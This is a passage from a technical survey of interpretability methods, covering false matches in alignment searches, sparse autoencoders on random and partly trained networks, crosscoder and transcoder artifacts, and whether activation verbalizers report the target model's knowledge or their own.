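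A rotation followed the model's own progress much more closely and came near a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Rotations therefore look more trustworthy, though they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself. The paper says it cannot turn the intuition in favour of linear maps into a formal argument.

The experiments also show that a map can exist without being learnable. The theorem implies that a map exists for the algorithm whose variable is the identity of the first object, but the trained nonlinear map stayed near chance on it. Its accuracy on the training data did not exceed 55% with 1.28 million examples, but reached 99% with 1,000, probably because it memorised them. The paper describes the map in its proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map will work on new inputs.

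The result depends on what is new about the test inputs. The main experiment with names used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. When the test names were also new, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model and remained perfect on the trained one. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned how to handle particular names, much as a probe can memorise a tag for each word.

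Success with new names does not show whether the model or the nonlinear map did the computing. A trained model may carry names forward in a consistent format, and the map could then compare them by a general rule.

### How a linear map can join unrelated directions

Restricting the alignment map to linear functions rules out the construction in the proof, but the map's computation can still be mistaken for the model's. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false matches that need only two directions in a model's state, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. The alignment map joins these directions even if the model never connects them itself.

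The main example concerns grammar. "The key" takes the verb "is", and "the keys" takes "are". The subject's gender doesn't affect the verb. A nonsensical algorithm could instead pair "the man" with "is" and "the woman" with "are". No competent model follows this rule, so an alignment search should fail.

Suppose the state contains two numbers, g and n. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second determines the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1.

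A rotation can read and write along a direction halfway between g and n. If v is the unit vector in that direction, the swap adds (v·(h_source − h_base))v to the base's state. When the base is a man and the source is a woman, h_source − h_base is (2, 0) and v is (1, 1)/√2, so the swap adds (1, 1). This raises n from −1 to 0, which is the threshold. If the two sexes were 3 apart along g, n would rise to 0.5 and the verb would become "are".

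An invertible linear map is more flexible, because it can read one direction and write along another. Let its coordinates be u = g and m = n − λg, where λ is a number of one's choice. Changing back gives n = m + λu, so swapping u has the following effect:

n_new = n_base + λ(g_source − g_base)

With λ = 1, the four possible swaps give these results:

| Base | Source | n before | n after | Verb after the swap |
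|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | −1 | 1 | are |
| Woman | Man | −1 | −3 | is |
| Man | Man | −1 | −1 | is |
| Woman | Woman | −1 | −1 | is |

The subject's sex now appears to control the verb. The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the verb, but only the map connects them.

In real models, the states vary more. When g and n are perpendicular, λ must meet two requirements. A swap between the sexes must move every state across the threshold, so λ times the smallest difference between the sexes must exceed the longest distance any state has to move. A swap within one sex must not change the verb, so λ times the largest difference within a sex must be less than the distance from any state to the nearest threshold. A suitable λ exists if the two groups are far apart along g and each group is tightly clustered. Sutter and colleagues prove that a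 linear map can then always produce the match. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, since a rotation cannot amplify the change.

The proof also relies on the model giving the algorithm's answer when a swap changes nothing. The grammar example fails this condition, because the last row of the table should read "are" under the nonsensical rule. A researcher who first checked whether the model follows the rule would have rejected the rule without any intervention. Because these sentences can continue grammatically in more than one way, the paper scores a swap by how far it shifts the odds between singular and plural verbs.

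### Grammar and carrying in real models

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After the rotation, the map applies an invertible linear function to just two coordinates, and the experimenters swap one of the two. For the nonsensical grammar rule, they trained the map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 new pairs. The map shifted the verb as intended in Pythia-1B, and did so more consistently across layers than a rotation did.

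Results for two other models suggest that rotations can also find false matches. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 8, compared with about 17 for the more flexible map. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12 or 13. For comparison, the more flexible map multiplied the odds by about 74 in Pythia-1B when it targeted real agreement between a subject's number and its verb.

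Few researchers would propose that a model chooses verbs by the subject's sex, so this false match is harmless. The second task is closer to ordinary research. It uses a hypothesis from a published benchmark for interpretability methods, that a model might add two-digit numbers by storing a carry variable, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. There is a carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. If so, swapping the second problem's value into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

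Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of these problems, but rotations found no carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map found one, with the strongest effect in layer 20. By the usual standard, this would be evidence that the model uses a carry variable and that rotations were too weak to reveal it.

Sutter and colleagues then moved the model's state to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without, but moving the state along it did not change the answer. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For real agreement in number, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and one direction could both separate the sentences and steer the verb.

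They also deleted the two coordinates from Llama's state. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than chance variation would explain, but far too small if the model needed these coordinates to carry. However, language models can sometimes compensate for losing a part they normally use, so this result doesn't rule out that Llama normally uses the coordinates.

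Sutter and colleagues point out that Llama may still have a carry variable, in a nonlinear form that their map didn't capture.

### The dispute over null spaces

A related problem had caused a dispute three years earlier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) examined experiments that swap only part of a state. They compared two perpendicular directions. The first separates the inputs but lies in the model's null space, the set of directions that don't affect later layers or the output. The second can change the output but is dormant, because the state's value along it normally doesn't differ between the inputs. A swap along a direction between the two uses the difference along the first to activate the second, as the rotation did with g and n. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and showed that it can also arise when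 researchers swap along several directions at once.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that sensible explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases Makelov and colleagues observed to how those experiments trained and evaluated the swaps. They also credited the earlier paper, which Geiger co-wrote, with moving the field forward.

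Part of the disagreement is about whether a swap may use the null space at all. Suppose a model stores the same feature in two units, p and q, and later layers use only q. For two inputs with opposite values, the states are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The natural direction for the feature runs through both units, so half of any swap along it changes p, which is in the null space. The swap still correctly reflects how the model represents the feature.

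Restricting the swap to the part that later layers read distinguishes this case from the grammar example. Swapping q alone still changes the feature from −1 to 1. Swapping n alone has no effect, because n is the same for a man and a woman. A swap can therefore involve the null space without being wrong. The swap in the grammar example is wrong because the difference along g introduces a change in n that the two inputs don't have.

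Sutter and colleagues drop the requirement that the separating direction lie in the null space. The separating direction may encode something the model uses for other tasks, and the steering direction may be active in normal use. They count a match as false if the two directions are causally unrelated within the model. They admit that this is hard to define for a deep network, but they offer two signs of it: the concepts are unrelated, or moving along one direction doesn't affect what the other does.

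The first sign is enough to decide the grammar example, but it doesn't help with addition, because a carry should add 10 to the answer. In the addition example, the evidence for a false match comes from the geometry, the deletion test and a further experiment with other numbers.

### Checks that expose a false match

That experiment works like a control task. Sutter and colleagues kept the carry as the separating property but trained new maps to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The maps succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases. Adding 3 when there is a carry would not help a model do addition. If the method finds a "carry adds 3" variable this easily, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model computes a "carry adds 10" variable. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, other researchers had already in 2024 adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks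 to interventions.

Restricting the map removes some false matches but can miss real ones. Rotations didn't produce the doubtful carry variable, but they would also miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. The GPT-2 results suggest that rotations can produce false matches too. It makes sense to start with rotations and to require more evidence when a match appears only with a more flexible map.

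Testing on new types of input exposed the maps that had learned particular names, but it doesn't reliably expose joined directions. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews of films, meals and similar things and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives new to the map, swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The model represents food and entertainment consistently, so the false connection carries over to new words. Swaps within one topic also shifted the sentiment, so testing swaps that should change nothing can reveal a problem.

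Comparing a trained model with random ones catches maps that can produce the result with any network. Geiger and colleagues ran this check in their original paper by applying rotations to untrained networks on the four-object task. Accuracy was no better than chance for small networks. It rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because the search then had many random mechanisms to choose from. They took this as reassurance that the method cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. But it also means that results for a wide trained network need to be compared with those for a random network of the same width.

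A false match like the one in addition would probably pass a comparison with fully random networks. The trained model would do better because it has learned a direction that reliably adds 10 to a sum and an untrained model has not, even if the trained model never connects that direction to the carry.

Swapping the whole state can expose joined directions when the two inputs differ only in the property under study. In the grammar example, moving the whole state from the sentence about a woman to the one about a man sets g to 1 and leaves n at −1, so the verb remains "is". If a partial swap changes the verb, it has moved n further than the real difference between the inputs would. In general, the whole-state swap changes n by n_source − n_base, while the false linear match changes it by λ(g_source − g_base), whatever n is in the source.

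Swapping the whole state cannot isolate a variable when the inputs differ in other ways. Moving the complete state at the last token from 18 + 11 to 27 + 64 would probably make the model answer 29, whether or not it has a carry variable. The swap also wouldn't have revealed the mistake about entailment in BERT, because the layer did contain both words and the model did use them. Finding that mistake required the second rotation.

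In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) regard a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that the model implements it. Their experiments suggest another way to test alignment methods. They wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and turned each into a transformer. They generated 100 variants of each transformer, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Because each network's algorithm is known, a trustworthy alignment method should match the sorting algorithm to the sorting networks and reject it for the counting ones. Sun and Toneva used the networks to test a different method, which compares models' internal states without proposing an algorithm. It gave an average similarity of 0.43 among the sorting programs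 and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

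## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's features or supply their own?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a trained network, often with hundreds of millions of weights, and a language model usually writes the descriptions of its latents. The latents still look like discoveries about the model being studied, because the SAE only learns to rebuild that model's activations. It needs no labels and, unlike an alignment search, no algorithm proposed by a researcher.

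### Training an SAE and naming its latents

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a layer can represent many more features than it has units, because each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, give the basic design:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

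The encoder turns the model's activation vector x into z, a long list of numbers with one entry per latent. The decoder gives each latent a direction and adds up the directions of the active latents to form x̂, a copy of x. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the copy's error. The second is a penalty, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations, that pushes most activations to zero. Training keeps the decoder's directions at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each token, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a batch of tokens as a whole.

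Naming the latents is a separate process:

1. Run many texts through the model and the SAE, and collect those where a latent is most active.
2. Mark the active tokens and ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and new examples, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The result is the auto-interpretability score.

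In the "detection" version of step 3, the judge picks the texts that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Both scores measure how well a description matches where the latent activates in text, and neither uses the target model's output.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. In SAEBench, 10 of the 14 test texts for each latent are random, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would usually score about 71%. Other studies use equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so the same judge would score 50%.

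### Three outside sources of structure

The input text is one source of the features a sparse autoencoder finds. A latent can activate on a single word just because that word has its own embedding, regardless of what the model later does with it.

The sparsity objective can also shape the features an SAE finds. Suppose a model represents "mammal" with a direction m and adds a perpendicular direction p for "pig", both of length 1. On the word "pig", the state is m + p. An SAE with one latent for each direction has a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single latent along (m + p)/√2 reconstructs the same state with a penalty of λ√2, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "pig" latent that includes the mammal direction and a "mammal" latent that is inactive on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. Someone reading the latents might conclude that the model does not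 treat pigs as mammals, although its state contains m.

The language model that writes the descriptions can also add meaning that isn't in the examples. In one network with entirely random weights, a latent's strongest examples were all occurrences of the token "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described the latent as representing people or entities with authority over something. Another latent was active on "small", and the language model described it as representing adjectives of size. The scoring may not penalise an overly broad description like this. If the inactive test texts are random, few will contain "large" or "tiny", so the broad description predicts the latent's activity almost as well as the narrow one.

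### SAEs on random transformers

Both examples come from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which applied the random-model control to SAEs. The paper used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions.

| Version | Weights and embeddings |
|---|---|
| Trained | The usual model |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights from before training |
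| Re-randomised | Every weight matrix redrawn from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, but with the trained input and output embeddings |
| Noise control | The trained weights, but a new random embedding every time a token occurs |

They trained SAEs on the activations of each version, then described and scored 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The trained and random versions also differed little in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations, compared with how much both differed from the noise control.

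The noise control keeps the model's trained weights, yet its latents are uninterpretable. A high score therefore seems to depend more on each token having a consistent embedding than on trained weights. The evidence is indirect, though, because the weights were never trained to process anything like random embeddings.

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference when they measured how many tokens a latent responds to. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the token entropy is

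H = −(the sum of p_t log₂ p_t over all tokens)

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in deeper layers, as one would expect if later latents represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

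High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, since the noise control's entropy was consistently high. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score, so a single description covered many different tokens. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse scores. Averaging the scores hides this difference, because a latent for one word counts as much as a latent for an abstract idea. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since "Car", "car" and "cars" can count as three tokens and give a latent for a single word an entropy above zero.

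### Why random networks look interpretable

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks preserve. Suppose that an input x is a mixture of a few active features z, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The same few features are active in Wx as in x, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE that could find the features in x may also find them in Wx. A transformer's embeddings have this sparse structure even without training. If z has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, then at each position exactly one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, and the columns of D are the embeddings.

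The other hypothesis is that random networks make their inputs sparser, or even create sparse structure where there was none. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from a few active features at a time, and normally distributed data with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs could reconstruct the feature-based data with much sparser activations than the normally distributed data. After both had passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, and even the outputs from the normally distributed data were fairly sparse. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

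The experiments support both hypotheses but don't establish which matters more in transformers. The latents reflect the text if random networks preserve its structure, and partly reflect the architecture if the networks create structure.

### Evidence that training matters

The earlier *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found clearer differences between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. Auto-interpretability scores for their SAE latents separated the two networks. Many of the random network's latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broader categories, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them convincingly.

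A 2024 study of board games by Karvonen and others also found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights. Heap and colleagues point out that chess differs from language, where a word for a concept appears in only a few texts, so a latent for the word can look like a latent for the concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any one move in the game's notation.

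In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 10 of the language model Pythia-1B, once with the model's trained weights and once with its random weights from step 0. Ordinary probes on the layer's state were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, on tasks such as recognising a person's profession from a biography. The random model's 84% probably reflects which words occur in the text. The 10-point difference is evidence that training made these properties easier to read, but it was measured with probes on the state itself, not with the SAEs.

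The trained model's SAEs also did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts, such as sparse probing, where a probe sees only the few latents that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it. The random model's SAEs did about as well as direct readings of its activations, or worse. But auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

The random model scored higher on one metric, targeted probe perturbation. This test trains a probe for each class, such as "dentist" or "architect", and sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero. The score is high if that class's probe loses accuracy and the others do not. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing the two models on this metric, because the random model's probes start from a lower accuracy. Their caution is reasonable, but a lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the random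 model's higher score, since it leaves less accuracy to lose. Perhaps the random model's classes depend on separate latents for single words, such as "teeth", which are easy to remove without affecting other classes.

### SAEs that learn only in part

Random transformers test what the model's training contributes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAE's own training instead. They used trained models and compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

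- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when to activate them.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above. This allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

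These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
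| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The average auto-interpretability score was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the paper's baselines in many of its tests, although the paper says that the baselines "match" them. The paper compared full training with five restricted variants, using two SAE designs and three layers across two models, for a total of 30 comparisons per metric. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per variant, so the tests may have had too little data to detect the other differences.

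The claim holds up best for the soft-frozen decoder. Full training significantly outperformed it in two of six comparisons for sparse probing and in none for causal editing. However, this baseline's latents can still move partway toward features. If a latent starts in direction w and a feature lies in a perpendicular direction y, the latent can move to 0.8w + 0.6y, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent doesn't have to be that close to benefit from learning.

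They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps the similarity in this example at about 0.31. Sparse probing fell only to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681. Good scores therefore don't require the decoder to learn the model's feature directions. This is unsurprising for sparse probing, which uses only the latents' activations, because the encoder was free to learn.

The causal editing test also involves training. It replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The latents to replace are chosen by training on whether the edit works. With 73,728 latents to choose from, this search may find a combination that works even if their directions are nearly random, much as an alignment search can.

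Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data where they knew the true features. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions appeared much more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance in activations without recovering most of the features that produced them.

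### Features that seem unique to one model

A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that compares two models, such as a base model and the chat model that developers made from it. Each latent has one activation f but two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat. If d_base has a length of almost zero, researchers have taken the latent to be a concept that chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the sparsity penalty can produce this result for concepts that both models have. For each latent, the penalty is proportional to

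f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

One error is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength s in the base model and strength 1 in the chat model, and that f = 1. If the base direction has the right orientation and length d, its part of the loss is

(s − d)² + λd

This is smallest at d = s − λ/2, or at d = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 0.15 in the base model gets a base direction of length zero, while its chat direction has length 0.8, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

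The other error is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on the same texts. The penalty is the same either way, because f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) = f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both errors, they take the direction of a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations. They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They detect shrinkage by applying this test to what the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling by applying it to what it did rebuild.

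In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the standard penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them showed at least one of the two errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both, because it has no penalty that shrinks directions and because using two latents for one concept takes up two places in its budget of active latents instead of one. Its chat-only latents included ones for false information and several reasons to refuse a request. Both crosscoders were trained on the same two models, so the training objective caused the difference in how specific their chat-only latents were.

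### Transcoders that take a different route

An SAE reconstructs a model's internal state, while a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. Researchers use transcoders to trace a model's computation, so a transcoder with the right outputs is still wrong if it computes them differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note on preliminary work, demonstrates this with a layer that computes absolute values. The layer adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x, and a transcoder trained on varied data learns the same two units.

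Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder developed a unit for this input alone. A unit of this type could compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and add the result to each of the first three outputs. On p it gives 3 − 2 = 1, so all three outputs are correct with one active unit instead of three. The sparsity penalty rewards this shortcut, and the unit became more likely with more repetition or a stronger penalty. The original layer treats p like any other input, so it was the transcoder that memorised it.

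If x₂ falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer lowers only the second output, whereas the memorising unit lowers all three to 0.9. Olah therefore trained the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. This removed the memorising unit in this example but left some other units slightly off.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem in a small network of logical operations. The units of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers, which lets them replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct connections. Suppose a model's first layer computes whether a and b are both 1, and its second layer computes whether that result and a third bit, c, are both 1. A single early transcoder unit could compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2) and write the final answer directly to the second layer's output. This would give the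 right answer for all eight inputs but omit the model's intermediate step.

### Testing latents on the model's behaviour

SAE claims are best supported when changing the named latents affects the model's output far more than changing a matched random set. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such a test on Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder. They grouped latents by the concepts that activated them, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin". They suppressed the groups for one fact, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the second fact's answer.

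Each random set had the same number of latents in each layer as the labelled set, but none from the concept groups. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended.

| Question | Pairs of facts | Labelled latents | Matched random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
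| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control tested whether the labelled latents worked only because they have more influence on the output. It used the most influential latents, regardless of label, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. This succeeded in 4.2% of pairs for capitals and 4.4% for books, so influence alone doesn't explain the effect.

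For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of concept groups and adjusted the amplification if the first attempt failed. The controls' strength was also adjustable, which makes the comparison fairer. But some combinations include latents for the answer itself, and amplifying the "Austin" latents can produce "Austin" without showing that the model reached it through "Texas". Strong amplification may also give latents effects they don't normally have.

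Comparing against random latents is not enough if the experiment never changes the model's behaviour. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) used a probe on SAE latents to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, setting the ten most important latents to zero changed the predicted probability by 0.431 on average, while zeroing random latents had almost no effect. However, the test covered only ten decisions, and zeroing the latents changed only the probe's input. Tatsat and Shater say that the test shows what the probe relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool.

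Birardi and Paulo's results support the claim that these groups of latents steer particular answers in Gemma and that similar random groups rarely do. The results don't show that the transcoder divides the model's computation into the model's own units. A stricter test would repeat the swaps with a partly frozen transcoder, but Korznikov and colleagues did not apply their baselines to transcoders.

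## When a language model describes activations, whose knowledge is it reporting?

A language model that names SAE latents is given only texts, and even then it can add meaning that the texts lack. A verbalizer is given the activations themselves. Unlike a probe, which reports only the property in its labels, a verbalizer can report almost anything that language can express, but its answer may come from its own knowledge instead of the target model's.

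### How activations enter a verbalizer

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert a single activation vector into a language model's processing:

1. Run the target model on a text, for example about a New Zealand coin, and save the state h at the last token in some layer.
2. Give the verbalizer a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The official currency of x".
3. While the verbalizer processes the placeholder, replace its state there with h.
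4. Let the verbalizer continue the prompt. If h carries enough information about New Zealand, the continuation should name the New Zealand dollar.

Patchscopes needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because the two models' states have the same format. If the verbalizer is a different model, researchers first fit a linear map from one model's states to the other's.

Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) does train the verbalizer. It inserts the states of all the tokens in one layer, adds a question about them from the LatentQA dataset, and adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make the right answer more likely.

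These methods are useful for interpretability to the extent that they convey privileged information, which is information about a model that can be obtained from its internal states but not from its inputs and outputs alone. A correct answer doesn't show that a method has done this because, as with Lyon and France, the state may contain only a trace of the words "New Zealand", and the verbalizer may have supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge.

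A study called Faithful-Patchscopes found that the verbalizer's familiar word associations can also override the information in the inserted activation, according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026).

### Answering without the activations

In their study of verbalizers, Li and colleagues first checked whether a common benchmark requires activations. The benchmark has six categories of factual questions, such as which sport an athlete plays or which company makes a product. They used two open-weight models with eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each as both target and verbalizer. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of model the input text and the question without any activations.

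| Method | What the answering model receives | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | States of all tokens in a layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | State of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | Input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes. Li and colleagues inserted each state into every layer of the verbalizer in turn, which gave 32 outputs for Llama, and counted the question as correct if any output contained the answer. The Patchscopes score is also unstable. When they ran the same evaluation sequentially on one processor instead of in parallel on several, the average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which is still below the baseline.

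With Llama, LIT did beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). This may reflect answering style, since only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted and the baseline tended to be wordy.

The tie between LIT and the baseline shows that the benchmark cannot detect privileged information. LIT may still have used the target's knowledge, but the baseline had access to the same knowledge, because it is a copy of the target and could compute the same activations from the same text.

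Li and colleagues then tested directly whether the questions could be answered from input text recovered from the activations. They trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset to rebuild text from layer 15 activations. Given the activations of all tokens, it reproduced the benchmark's texts almost word for word. An ordinary Llama that saw only the rebuilt text and the question then averaged 0.64 across the six categories, the same as LIT.

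A single state gave less accurate copies of the text, in which "May 2, 2003" might become "September 23, 2003". Answers based on them averaged about 0.31 with the better of two rebuilding models. Patchscopes, also limited to one state and one output per question, averaged about 0.10. Recovering the text, or *text inversion*, is therefore enough to explain most of the scores on this benchmark.

When Ministral served as the verbalizer for Llama's activations, LIT scored between 0.00 and 0.20 in each category. Ministral could answer most of the questions itself, so it evidently failed to recover the input from Llama's activations. Li and colleagues say their training may have been inadequate for this. A verbalizer has to learn to recover input text, even when the activations contain the necessary information.

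### Invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about 72 invented people. They wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each person, covering six attributes such as country, favourite food and favourite sport. In the first version of the data, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, they shuffled the attributes, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, both names and attributes are fantasy, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

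The researchers gave the target only "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the verbalizer about him. These are LIT's accuracies on country of origin with Llama, scored against both sets of facts.

| What the target learned | Scored against the original facts | Scored against the shuffled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Both high scores are in the first column. They would lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right if the answers came from the target. LIT answered "Pakistan" because of the name, regardless of what the target had learned about Aziz. A researcher who saw only the 0.72 would have taken it as evidence that LIT could read the target's new knowledge.

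On the fantasy facts, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero for every attribute, although the target could complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly for 50% to 92% of people, depending on the attribute. The verbalizers' failure has at least two possible explanations. They may have been unable to read the facts or to produce a word like "Zephyrball". Or the facts may not have been in the activations, because a model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text makes it relevant, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't make a sport relevant.

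Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on fantasy facts too. They used 200 new people and at most ten possible values per attribute, and tested all methods on 40 people held out from the verbalizer's training. They also trained a linear probe to check what the activations contained, and repeated the test with an ordinary Llama as the target, which had not been trained on the fantasy facts. The results are averages over the six attributes.

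| Who knows the fantasy world | Patchscopes | LIT | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.37 | 0.27 | not tested |

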